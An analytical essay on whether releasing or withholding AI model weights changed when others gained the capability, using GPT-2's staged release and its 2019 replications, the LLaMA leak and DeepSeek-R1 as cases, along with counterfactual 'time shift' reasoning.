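# How much releasing or withholding AI models changed: replication after GPT-2, LLaMA and DeepSeek-R1

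## What a model release contains, and the episodes compared

A company that trains a large AI model has to decide how much of it to share. It can put the model online for anyone to download, sell access to it, describe it in a paper and keep the rest private, or say nothing. Developers have made different choices since 2019, and after several landmark models, other groups soon copied the result, matched it or built on it. People draw different conclusions from these cases about how much one developer's decision to release or withhold a model changed when the rest of the world got the capability.

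On 14 February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, but declined to publish the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributed the decision to the risk that people might use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale, such as misleading news articles and spam. Six months later, while the full version was still unpublished, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released a version that two master's students had built (*OpenGPT-2*). OpenAI published the full version in November, nine months after announcing GPT-2.

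OpenAI had expected copies, and acknowledged in its announcement that some researchers could reproduce the work. It claimed only that withholding the model would initially limit who did so and allow time to discuss the risks. Vanya Cohen, one of the two students, told MIT Technology Review that withholding had slowed research on countermeasures more than replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for detecting the text they generate. OpenAI released a good deal, and these claims are hard to weigh without knowing what it withheld.

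### The parts of a release

Announcing a model reveals that the result is possible. That knowledge can prompt others to try even when they have no details, and the developer cannot take it back. OpenAI's post told readers that GPT-2 was a direct scale-up of an earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and more than ten times the training data. A competent reader could infer that a bigger version of a known design was enough to produce coherent paragraphs of text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, conceded that secrecy was no longer a workable strategy once the company had described GPT-2 and released the smallest version, because motivated groups could replicate the rest.

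A paper adds at least an outline of the method. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes what an outsider could do with each component of a model. Knowing the architecture (the types of layers and how they connect) helps someone train a similar model, but they would still lack much of what they need in practice, including the settings that made training work well. They would also lack what Seger and colleagues call tacit knowledge, which only certain researchers and engineers inside the laboratories have and which a release is unlikely to contain.

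Training code supplies more of what an outsider needs to reproduce a model. It defines the architecture, measures the model's errors and updates the network to reduce them, so an outsider who has it can run the whole process from scratch, given data and enough computing power. If the developer also publishes its best settings, the outsider can skip an expensive search for them. Inference code is worth much less because it only runs a model that has already been trained, and other programmers can write their own without matching the original. The "sampling code" that OpenAI published for GPT-2 in February 2019 was inference code, and the company kept the training code private.

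A release can also include the training data. An outsider with the data and the training code can train the model and study what went into it. Withholding the data is a weaker barrier when the developer explains how it was collected, as OpenAI partly did for GPT-2. OpenAI did not release the 8 million web pages it used, but it explained in a footnote to its announcement that they came from links on the discussion site Reddit that had received at least three "karma", the site's measure of approval.

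The weights are the numbers a model has learned by the end of training, and they are the part of a release that matters most in the episodes below. They do nothing without the architecture, but anyone who has both can run the model, or train it further, at a tiny fraction of what it cost to create. Releasing the weights also takes control away from the developer. Seger and colleagues point out that a user of the image generator Stable Diffusion could remove its safety filter by deleting a single line of inference code. Publication is also permanent, because a hosting site can delete its own copy but not the copies people have already downloaded.

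A group that has a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated the hardware needed to run two large downloadable models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips even at reduced numerical precision, which would cost about $200,000 before servers. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needed around $256,000 of newer chips. Renting is often easier, and smaller models can run on a personal computer. But a particular group may not be able to use a model until some time after its developer publishes the weights.

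The remaining option is to keep the weights private and let outsiders send questions to the model, usually for a fee, through a website or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests). The developer can then filter requests, watch for misuse and cut people off. Some developers also let customers train a model further through the API and can inspect the examples those customers supply. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, treats OpenAI's GPT-3 platform as one of several experiments with new ways of sharing prompted by concern about risk. Even with these controls, customers can collect a model's answers and train another model on them.

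Developers release different combinations of these parts, and the usual terms obscure the differences. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaced "open" and "closed" with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Most models that companies advertise as open source are downloadable rather than fully open. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so users cannot reproduce the model from scratch. "Open-weight" is a more accurate term for a model whose weights anyone can download, whatever else its developer withholds.

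Developers normally publish too little for outsiders to rebuild a model exactly. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a third party with only the weights, only the training code or only the dataset cannot reconstruct the model, or even check that the published weights came from the published procedure. Even a release with every listed component would not guarantee identical weights on a second run. Exact reproduction is a suitable standard for auditors, but people who only want the capability can accept a looser one, because a different set of weights can perform as well as the original or better.

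### Why the first stage of training costs more

Developers build these models in stages, each of which changes the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence, which starts with pre-training. The developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. This takes weeks or months and produces a base model, which has learned a broad range of patterns and information but has not been prepared for any particular use.

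Post-training is further training that starts from the base model's weights. The developer may use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on worked examples of the desired behaviour. It may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring process rewards the good ones. In mathematics and programming, a program can do the scoring by checking whether an answer is correct. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, get part of their ability from this kind of training.

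Pre-training can cost hundreds of times as much as post-training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists $5.328 million for pre-training and $10,000 for post-training, assuming chips rent for $2 an hour. Most of the difference comes from the amount of training data. DeepSeek trained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), at about 180,000 chip-hours per trillion, for a total of 2.664 million chip-hours. Post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, because the model could already handle language and DeepSeek only had to adjust how it behaved.

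I would not be safe to treat that ratio as typical.

The ratio varies with the model and the method. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a model whose developers also publish their data and code, puts most of the chip-hours in pre-training too, but notes that post-training takes a non-trivial share, partly because the team had to run each stage many times to find good settings. Reinforcement learning for reasoning can also cost far more than DeepSeek's $10,000. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) puts the cost of that stage at $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1, another Chinese model. That is about fifty times the cost of DeepSeek-V3's post-training and a tenth of the cost of its pre-training, though the comparison is rough because the models differ.

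When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can skip pre-training, the expensive stage, and start from the cheap one. Outsiders without the weights have to pay for pre-training themselves, though the cost falls over time. Seger and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3, the most powerful model of its type available in June 2020, cost at least $4.6 million to train, and another that an equally powerful model could have been trained for $450,000 by September 2022, thanks to better chips and more efficient algorithms. The second figure is theoretical and doesn't show that anybody built such a model at that price.

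### The five episodes

Five releases between 2019 and 2025 cover most of the range. OpenAI released the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and the reasoning model o1, Meta released the language model LLaMA, and DeepSeek released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

| Model and developer | Date | What the developer released | What it kept back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019; later stages in May, August and November | In February: paper, sampling code and the smallest model's weights. Larger weights followed in stages | In February: the three larger sets of weights, the training code and the dataset |
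| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | June 2020 | Paper; access to the model through OpenAI's platform | Weights, training code and the assembled dataset |
| LLaMA (Meta) | February 2023 | Paper and inference code; weights for approved researchers | Weights from the general public, until a leak about a week later; training code |
| o1 (OpenAI) | September 2024, as a preview | Test results; access through ChatGPT and the API | Weights, training code, data and the details of the method |
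| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | Weights; paper describing the training method | Training code and data |

GPT-2 has several release dates because OpenAI released it in stages, starting with the smallest version. The four versions had 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though OpenAI's first posts gave slightly lower counts for the smaller three. Before releasing the larger models publicly, OpenAI let four research organizations study them, some under a legal agreement and some through a secure interface. When OpenAI released the 1.5-billion-parameter weights, it acknowledged that other groups had released larger language models since August, and said it was finishing the process to give the field a test case of a full staged release.

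The reasoning models o1 and R1 are more closely matched. Bengio and colleagues report that R1 performed comparably to o1 on a number of benchmarks, yet OpenAI withheld o1's weights and DeepSeek published R1's. DeepSeek did not release its training code or data, so anyone who wanted to repeat the training, rather than run the model, still had to write code and assemble data.

LLaMA is hard to classify, partly because sources disagree about which code Meta released. Seger and colleagues cite it as a case of a developer releasing training code without weights, whereas Bengio and colleagues say that Meta's Llama models come with inference code only. The leak is a bigger complication. Meta approved researchers case by case, but within about a week the weights were circulating publicly, giving the public access that Meta had not chosen to grant. Later work on those weights is therefore much better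 evidence of what happens once weights are public than of what restricted access would have achieved had it held.

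## What it means for a release to change when a capability arrives

The LLaMA leak gave the public weights that Meta had meant only for approved researchers. Judging how much the leak changed also requires knowing when the public would have had an equally good model without it, a date nobody could observe once the weights had leaked.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened after a decision and what would have happened had the decision gone the other way. A time shift expresses that difference in months. For a capability *c*, a group of users *g* and two possible decisions, it is

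$$\text{time shift}(c,g) = T_{\text{withhold}}(c,g) - T_{\text{release}}(c,g)$$

where *T* is the date on which the group can first use the capability under each decision. A result of six means that the release gave the group access six months earlier than withholding would have. A result of zero means that the group would have had access on the same date either way. The result can even be negative, if a release discourages somebody else from building something better.

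A time shift is the difference between a date that occurred and one that has to be estimated or, occasionally, can be observed by other means. It differs from a lag, which is the observed time between two models reaching the same level of performance and can be measured from two actual dates.

The time shift also differs from marginal risk, which safety assessments use more often. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines marginal risk as the risk that an open release adds to the risks from existing alternatives, such as closed models. Marginal risk compares a new model with what is already available on the day of release, whereas the time shift depends on what would have come next. A model could be far ahead of every existing alternative and still have a time shift of one week if a rival was about to publish an equally capable model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*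 (2026) notes that later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety protections, which is another reason to look past the day of release.

### Naming the capability, the group and the decisions

One decision to release or withhold a model can shift the arrival of some capabilities more than others. In February 2019, GPT-2 wrote more coherent text than the models people could already download, but Google's BERT, an earlier language model, was about as good at tasks such as classifying text. *The Artefacts of Intelligence* argues that withholding GPT-2 to prevent automated surveillance would have had no clearly identifiable effect, because GPT-2 was at best marginally better than BERT at the relevant tasks. The time shift could therefore be near zero for sorting large amounts of text and several months for writing fake news articles.

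The date a capability arrived can depend on whether it is judged by test scores or by the quality of the model's writing. One researcher mocked OpenAI's caution by pointing out that GPT-2 had improved on the previous best result for predicting words in Wikipedia articles by only 0.8 on the usual error measure. That was a small gain, but people who used the model thought its writing had improved a great deal.

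The time shift differs between groups because people get access by different routes. OpenAI's own staff could use GPT-2 whatever the company published, so their time shift was zero. A business that only wants a model's answers may be able to buy them through an API, and gains little from having the weights. Someone who wants to retrain the model without the developer's supervision has to wait until weights are available.

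"Release" and "withhold" can each mean several levels of access. Arguments about withholding tend to confuse whether to publish the weights or only the paper with whether to publish anything at all. OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement concerned the choice about weights, and by the time anyone outside the company could debate that choice, OpenAI had already announced the model.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has finished a model and could release it at month 0. Rival A will release the weights of an equally good model at month 14 whatever the developer does. Rival B could do the same at month 9, but only if it can read the developer's paper. The group in question is everyone who wants to download such a model and has the hardware to run it. The dates are invented.

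| What the developer does | Whose model people can download first | Month |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the paper and the weights | The developer's | 0 |
| Publishes only the paper | Rival B's | 9 |
| Publishes nothing | Rival A's | 14 |

Releasing the weights rather than the paper alone brings the capability forward by 9 months. Releasing everything rather than nothing brings it forward by 14. The 5-month difference is the effect of the paper, which lets B get there before A. A developer who has already published the paper is therefore deciding only about the other 9 months.

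Now suppose that the developer publishes the weights and a student releases a derivative one month later. That month is how long the student took to adapt a model someone else had trained. Neither the 9 nor the 14 can be calculated from it, because the student had nothing to adapt until the developer published. A hundred derivatives in the same month would show that many people wanted the weights, but not the date of B's model.

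Tracking rivals' models is better than tracking derivatives, but it can underestimate or overestimate the effect of the release. If B studies the released weights and finishes at month 4, an observer who treats the lag as the time shift will estimate 4 months instead of 9. If B cancels its model because the free one is good enough, the first independent model is A's at month 14, and the observer's estimate will be 5 months too high. The lag equals the time shift only if the release doesn't change B's schedule.

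The answer also depends on the group. A university that cannot get suitable hardware until month 6 could run the developer's model from month 6 or B's from month 9, so releasing the weights rather than only the paper gives it the capability 3 months sooner.

### Why withheld models are better evidence

When a developer withholds a model's weights, the delay runs from the day it announced the finished model, when it could have published the weights, to the day people can first download a good copy. *The Artefacts of Intelligence* estimates that it took about four to seven months before a malicious actor could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2. That is an estimate of how much later malicious actors could have obtained such a model because OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages instead of publishing all the weights in February 2019.

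Some researchers knowingly undermined OpenAI's staged release by copying the model, and their copies count when measuring how much the policy delayed access. They would have had no reason to make them if OpenAI had published everything at once, but people's reactions to withholding are part of its effect. Withholding a model delays access less when it prompts others to replicate it.

The evidence has other limits. The people who copied GPT-2 had read OpenAI's paper, so their speed is much better evidence about the effect of withholding the weights than about the effect of publishing nothing. A government or criminal group that trained its own version would have little reason to announce it, so the first copy may predate the first public one. If the developer releases the weights before anyone else has made a copy, an observer can conclude that continued withholding would have delayed access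 at least until that date, but can't tell how much longer the delay would have lasted.

Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English natural philosopher, withheld many discoveries that remained unknown after his death, and other scientists later made them again. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts how the American sociologist Robert K. Merton used this as evidence that discoveries do not depend on one exceptional mind. The later scientists did not know of Cavendish's results, so the dates of their work show how long other scientists went without them.

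A published discovery provides no such comparison. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* explains that once a result is public, the people best able to find it independently are likely to hear about it and work on something else. An inventor gains nothing by reinventing a patented device, and an academic gets little credit for coming second. A published result can therefore look like one person's achievement even if several others were a few months away from it.

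AI models pose an additional problem because followers who continue their work can use whatever the first developer published. If others quickly copy a withheld model, that is evidence that withholding it caused little delay. But if successors to a released model appear just as quickly, their speed alone doesn't show whether they depended on the release or would have appeared on the same dates without it.

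### Would somebody else have got there?

To estimate the missing date for a released model, we need to ask who else was on course to produce one. Sociologists have studied a general form of this question for more than a century. They call it multiple discovery, when two or more people make the same discovery independently. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber published an influential paper on it in 1917. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on a single inventor.

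Kelly (2010) gives some of Ogburn and Thomas's examples, which run from 1420 to 1901. Five men had claims to the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have independently applied electricity to railways. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

Merton went further and proposed in 1961 that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made. One of his arguments was that scientists worry about priority and hurry to publish, which suggests that they expect somebody else to make the discovery if they delay. On this view, as the historian Brooke summarizes it, somebody else would have produced Darwin's theory if Darwin had not.

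All this is evidence that rivals like A in the example exist, but it doesn't show when they would make the discovery. A discovery that is certain to be made could still come ten years later without a particular person. Merton thought that exceptional scientists speed up discovery, each doing the work of a considerable number of less talented ones. In his view, one person could bring a discovery forward by a long time, but not indefinitely.

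Lists of multiple discoveries also have a selection problem. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, noted that we usually know who succeeded but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. A discovery is therefore inevitable only under conditions that nobody has specified well. If fewer people work on a problem, a discovery that seemed inevitable may not happen for a long time.

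Studies that count ordinary discoveries as well as famous ones find much less duplication. Clancy reviews several. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project. Assuming they were halfway through on average, Clancy puts the chance of being beaten over a whole project at about 2.5%. A study of structural biology, where researchers usually deposit their protein models confidentially before publication, found independent duplicates for 2.9% of proteins. Even on generous assumptions, only about 0.02% of successful US patent applications faced a rival claim to the same invention.

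These rates allow a rough estimate of how long a dropped idea would go unpublished. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody does so for 20 years is 67% at the lower rate (0.98^20) and 54% at the higher one. At 10% a year, it falls to 12%. Clancy chose 10% as an illustrative rate for an important idea and did not measure it, but there is good evidence that the rate is higher for important ideas. In the structural biology data, the most popular cluster of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster.

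Large language models in 2019 look much more like the popular proteins than like the median ones. In January of that year, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2, Google researchers published a blog post that described a related design and listed generating long, realistic articles among its possible uses. *The Artefacts of Intelligence* reports that, according to a member of OpenAI's policy team, the post influenced the company's plans because Google seemed likely to release such a model in the ordinary way. OpenAI therefore had specific reason to think that a rival A existed, although a blog post about possible uses is weak evidence of when Google would release a model.

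Clancy's review also suggests why an announcement can matter even without technical detail. Discoveries whose importance is hard to see in advance would take the longest for someone else to make, because few people try. Announcing a striking result shows that it is possible and important, which could help a rival reach it sooner even if its engineers learn nothing from the paper.

Wars have occasionally created something closer to an experiment by cutting scientists off from each other's research. After the First World War began, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. A study that Clancy describes compared paper titles and found that the two sides increasingly worked on different subjects. If discoveries were inevitable in the strong sense, both sides would have kept making the same ones.

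The Cold War kept mathematicians apart for longer. After it ended, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis got help from a Soviet colleague on a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years, and found that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. But the sudden arrival of Soviet mathematics had no obvious large effect on the quality of American work. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the Iron Curtain anyway, or that both sides may have discovered them. We can't learn much about AI companies from either war, because these companies hire each other's staff and can test each other's products.

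### Several releases that would each have been enough

Sometimes more than one developer is ready to release the same capability. Lemley recalls in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for patents on the telephone on the same day. If either man had not filed, there would still have been a telephone filing that day. Each man's individual effect on the date of the first filing was therefore zero, but that doesn't mean someone else would have filed that day if neither man had.

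The same thing happens if we add to the invented example a rival, C, that will release equally good weights at month 1 whatever the developer does. If the developer publishes only its paper, people get C's model at month 1 instead of waiting until month 9 for B's, so the developer's own release brings the date forward by only 1 month. C's release doesn't change the date if the developer has already released at month 0. But if both withhold their weights, people have to wait until month 9 for B's model. The two releases together therefore bring the date forward by 9 months, although their separate effects add up to 1.

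Each number is right for a different decision. A developer that cannot influence C should use 1 month to estimate the effect of its own choice. An agreement or a law that binds both companies could delay access by 9 months, so anyone judging such a measure should use that figure. Confusion arises when somebody uses the estimate for one company's decision to argue that a rule for all companies would achieve nothing.

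OpenAI's release of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 resembles this case. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risks, and that other leading open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, performed comparably. People could already download those models, so judging by that test, withholding gpt-oss-120b would have delayed access to this capability little, if at all.

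Test scores alone are not enough to support that conclusion. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a study of gpt-oss before its release, judged the marginal risk to be small but warned that models with similar scores might differ in other ways, such as ease of fine-tuning. It also described how a series of releases could gradually raise the capability of open models to a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step. Comparing each model only with the previous one would miss this cumulative effect, even if every comparison were accurate.

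### Projects that a free model replaces

Rival B's decision to cancel its model made the observer's task harder in the example, but it was also a real effect of the release. If free weights are good enough, a company may adapt them rather than pay for pre-training. This saves money in the short run, but the company may lose the chance to build the staff and experience it would need to train a better model later.

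A time shift can be negative, meaning that a release delays a capability. Suppose that B, had it continued, would have used what it learned to release a much better model at month 20. Because B stopped, the first model of that standard comes from A at month 26. Releasing the weights still makes the original capability arrive 9 months earlier than releasing the paper alone, but it delays the later one by 6 months.

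Patents provide some evidence that people abandon work when they learn that it duplicates someone else's. The US patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted them, but later began disclosing most of them after 18 months. Clancy cites a study of applicants just before and after the change, which found that earlier disclosure led to 5% to 15% fewer applications that overlapped with ones already pending.

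That figure is hard to apply to AI. A patent stops the second inventor from selling the same device, but a second AI company can sell its model even if a similar one is free, so it has more reason to continue. On the other hand, published weights give a competitor a working product to use, which a patent does not. The *International AI Safety Report* observes that the frameworks of companies that release open-weight models often become industry standards, and names Meta's Llama models as an example. That is consistent with a free model replacing other projects, but many of the people who built on Llama could never have afforded to train such a model, so they had no project to cancel.

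### Wider access and a faster frontier

A release can give many people a capability without making the best AI models any better. When DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's customers had been able to use the comparable o1 for about six weeks, and a preview of it for about four months. People could already pay for answers from a reasoning model, but R1 newly let them download a model of that standard and retrain it. How much they gained from this depends on when another developer would have published comparable weights.

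Whether R1 also brought forward the next advance is a separate question, about when any of the leading developers first reaches a higher level of performance. A release might bring that date forward if its paper contains a method the leaders lacked, or if many outsiders find improvements the leaders can adopt. It might have no effect if the leaders already knew the method, and it might push the date back if it replaces projects like B's.

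Because of this, evidence that a release widened access doesn't show whether it changed progress at the frontier. A thousand derivatives of a model may give a capability to people who lacked it without doing anything the leading closed models couldn't already do. Conversely, a paper published without weights might help two or three large companies considerably but give everyone else nothing to download.

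### Counting users as well as months

A single date treats access as all or nothing, but a copy may be worse than the original, and people take time to adopt it. A fuller measure follows the number of users over time under each decision and adds up the difference between the two:

$$\text{impact} = \int_0^H \left[N_{\text{release}}(t) - N_{\text{withhold}}(t)\right]dt$$

Here *N* is the number of people using the capability in month *t*, counting a person as a fraction if their model is less useful than the original. *H* is the month the comparison ends. On a graph, the impact is the area between the two curves.

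Suppose, again with invented numbers, that releasing the weights would give 10,000 people a fully capable model from month 0. If the developer publishes only its paper, those people have no model until month 9, when B releases one that is 80% as useful. At month 14, A releases one as good as the original. Releasing the weights would therefore add 90,000 user-months over the first nine months and 10,000 × 0.2 × 5, or 10,000, over the five months with B's weaker model, for a total of 100,000.

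Using dates alone requires deciding whether B's model counts. The time shift is 9 months if it does and 14 if it doesn't. Using the area avoids that choice but requires deciding what "80% as useful" means, which may be just as hard, particularly if the copy is as good as the original for some uses and useless for others.

The area also depends on access that the developer sells. If 4,000 of the 10,000 people could get everything they needed through the developer's API from month 0, releasing the weights would make no difference to them, and the impact would fall from 100,000 to 60,000 user-months. The date when people could first download a model would not change.

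If withholding leaves some people permanently without a good model, the curves never meet, so the area between them keeps growing and the total depends on the choice of *H*. If the release replaces a project that would have produced something better, the curves may cross, and later losses then cancel some of the earlier gains.

Adding up users in this way suits effects that grow with use, such as the amount of research people do with a model or the volume of spam they send. It is less suitable for a severe harm that one person could cause, where the important date is when the first person both able and willing to cause it gets access. Counting the other 9,999 users does not help to estimate that date.

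## How close a copy has to be: the GPT-2 replications of 2019

While OpenAI was withholding the full GPT-2, others made several attempts to copy it. One copy was worse than the smallest model OpenAI had already published, and another was probably close to the full one. How long the withholding delayed access depends on which of these copies count as replications.

### OpenAI's four releases

In February 2019, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, without announcing a release schedule. It first described the policy as a staged release in May, when it published the second model.

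| Date (2019) | Model size | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Paper and sampling code |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four models, part of the training data, and a simple detector of GPT-2's writing |
| August | 774 million | A report on the policy and a legal agreement that other developers could reuse |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

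Many sources from 2019 call the first two models 117M and 345M, after OpenAI's early miscounts.

The prospect of copies influenced OpenAI's release decisions. When it released the 355-million-parameter model, OpenAI reasoned that many others could already train something as capable, and said it had also considered when others were likely to make copies. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though it knew of no public release of a full-sized version. Since those groups already had the capability, withholding the model could only delay people who needed somebody else to publish the weights.

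### Leahy's copy

On 6 June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated the 1.5-billion-parameter model. He had never worked with this type of model before. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

Google lent Leahy its own AI chips, called TPUs, through a free programme for researchers. Toby Shevlane, who interviewed Leahy for *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, recounts that the first chips had too little memory and that Leahy had more or less given up when Google's staff wrote to ask for feedback. He said he would need a full cluster, and they gave him one. Leahy valued the computing power at about $43,000. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimated that he had worked on the project for about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and had spent €600 to €800 of his own money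 on cloud services to build the dataset, test the code and run the experiments.

Leahy, an undergraduate, seemed to have copied GPT-2 sixteen weeks after OpenAI announced it. Rowan Zellers, a researcher who had just led a similar project, shared Leahy's post and argued that the apparent copy reflected badly on OpenAI's policy. But on 13 June Leahy cancelled the release because he did not want to undermine a norm of caution that might matter for more dangerous models later. By then, OpenAI had also helped him test the model properly. It performed poorly, and he published the results in an *Addendum*.

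| Test (lower is better) | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | Leahy's model | Best score before GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 | 39.14 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 | 99 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 | 46.54 |

These scores are perplexities, which measure how well a model predicts a text. At each point in the text, the tester records the probability *p* that the model gave to the word (or piece of a word) that actually came next. Over *N* words,

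$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 in 20 would score 20. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when the final sentence alone isn't enough to guess it. GPT-2's score on LAMBADA corresponds to an average probability of about 12% for the right word, and the score of Leahy's model to less than 1%.

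On all three tests, Leahy's model did worse than the best models from before GPT-2, although some of those had the advantage of training on the same kind of text as the test. It also did worse than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download and which scores 29.41 on WikiText-2, according to a Hugging Face forum thread, *Evaluation results in training GPT-2 on WikiText-2*. Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as that one. He thought that someone could save a good deal of computing by training his model further, so publishing it would have given others a head start at most.

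Leahy had at least as much computing power as OpenAI and followed the paper as closely as he could. Hardware determines how fast training runs, but the result also depends on the text and on how the training program adjusts the network after each mistake. OpenAI had published neither its training code nor all of its settings, so Leahy had to guess how the size of the adjustments should change over time. He replaced the usual adjustment algorithm, Adam, with Adafactor, which needs less memory, because his chips could not hold both Adam and a model this size. He also collected his own text from newer Reddit links than OpenAI's and favoured long documents.

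Leahy believed he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix, but decided not to continue. Zellers, whom Shevlane also interviewed, thought the main mistake was using too little data, probably combined with some poor settings, and that Leahy could have done far better with another month and more money. If they were right, which nobody tested, the missing details would have delayed a beginner by weeks rather than years.

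Leahy had not noticed the problem when he made his announcement. He had let test material mix with his training data, used measures he did not fully understand, and posted writing samples from a half-trained version of the model. Anyone who took the announcement at face value would have expected his copy to end the delay on 1 July, after four and a half months, but the copy could not have done so.

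### Grover and OpenGPT-2

Zellers's own model, Grover, was a more serious rival. His team, from the University of Washington and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, started work on it in April and announced it in late May. Its largest version was comparable in size to the full GPT-2, but the team trained it only on news articles. Users could steer it by supplying a headline and a web address. In the team's tests, people rated propaganda-style articles written by Grover as more trustworthy than those written by humans.

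The team did not publish the largest version at first, but when researchers emailed Zellers, he searched for their names on Google and then sent it to them. Shevlane judges this process very insecure. Misleading news was one of OpenAI's main worries, and after three and a half months, a plausible email might have been enough to obtain a model at least as good as GPT-2 at writing it.

The Grover team published its training code in full. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the two master's students at Brown University who built OpenGPT-2, adapted that code to GPT-2's training task and kept most of its settings. This spared them much of the guesswork that Leahy had faced.

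Gokaslan and colleagues had to rebuild the training data. They took links with more than three upvotes from an archive of Reddit posts, extracted the text and kept only English. They removed near-duplicates and documents shorter than 128 tokens. They also removed Wikipedia, because several tests draw on it. They published the result as OpenWebText. It differed from OpenAI's dataset, since a sample that OpenAI had released included documents as short as 40 tokens. The students asked OpenAI's researchers for details but got no answer.

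They estimated that training the model took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again supplied for free. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the whole project used $500,000 worth of computing to train ten models, and that the first was the best. He thought that somebody willing to wait more than a month could have trained one for under $10,000.

The students published the weights on 22 August and reported "similar perplexities over most datasets". Shevlane read their figures as showing that OpenGPT-2 was generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the 774-million-parameter version. The students made these measurements themselves, and Leahy's case shows how badly such measurements can go wrong. Nobody appears to have published an independent test comparing OpenGPT-2 with the full GPT-2. The closest evidence is a remark by Solaiman and colleagues, who had the original and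 described the students' model as similar to it.

Small differences in perplexity may not mean much. The GPT-2 scores in Leahy's addendum are about 2% worse than the ones OpenAI first published for WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank, even though both are for the same model.

The chip company NVIDIA announced an 8.3-billion-parameter language model in August and published the code but not the weights. In September the software company Salesforce published the weights of CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that let users choose a style, such as that of a Reddit conspiracy-theory forum. Zellers's team released the largest Grover the same month, reasoning that similar models were already public. So even if OpenGPT-2 was worse than the students believed, people could download a model comparable to GPT-2 about seven months after OpenAI announced it.

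### What readers noticed

A slightly weaker copy may be good enough for some purposes. OpenAI was worried about deceptive text, so readers' reactions are a sensible test. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain measured those reactions for the report by Solaiman and colleagues. OpenAI generated 300 news stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each model, 200 people read a story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a credibility score out of 10.

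The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the full GPT-2. The first doubling in size added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19, which was not statistically significant. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the full model.

If OpenGPT-2 was in fact between the two largest models in quality, readers would probably have found its stories about as convincing as theirs. But a sample of 200 per model could easily miss a modest difference, and the averages don't show the difference in top scores. Nineteen people gave the full model perfect marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter version. Somebody who generated many stories and used only the best might have gained more from the full model than the averages suggest. The test also covered only one news event, so it provides little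 evidence about spam or other uses such as writing code.

In *Reproducing GPT2 125M*, the blogger suzyahyah (2025) used OpenWebText to make a copy of the smallest GPT-2. The copy matched the original on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, but could not match it on LAMBADA or in perplexity on WikiText.

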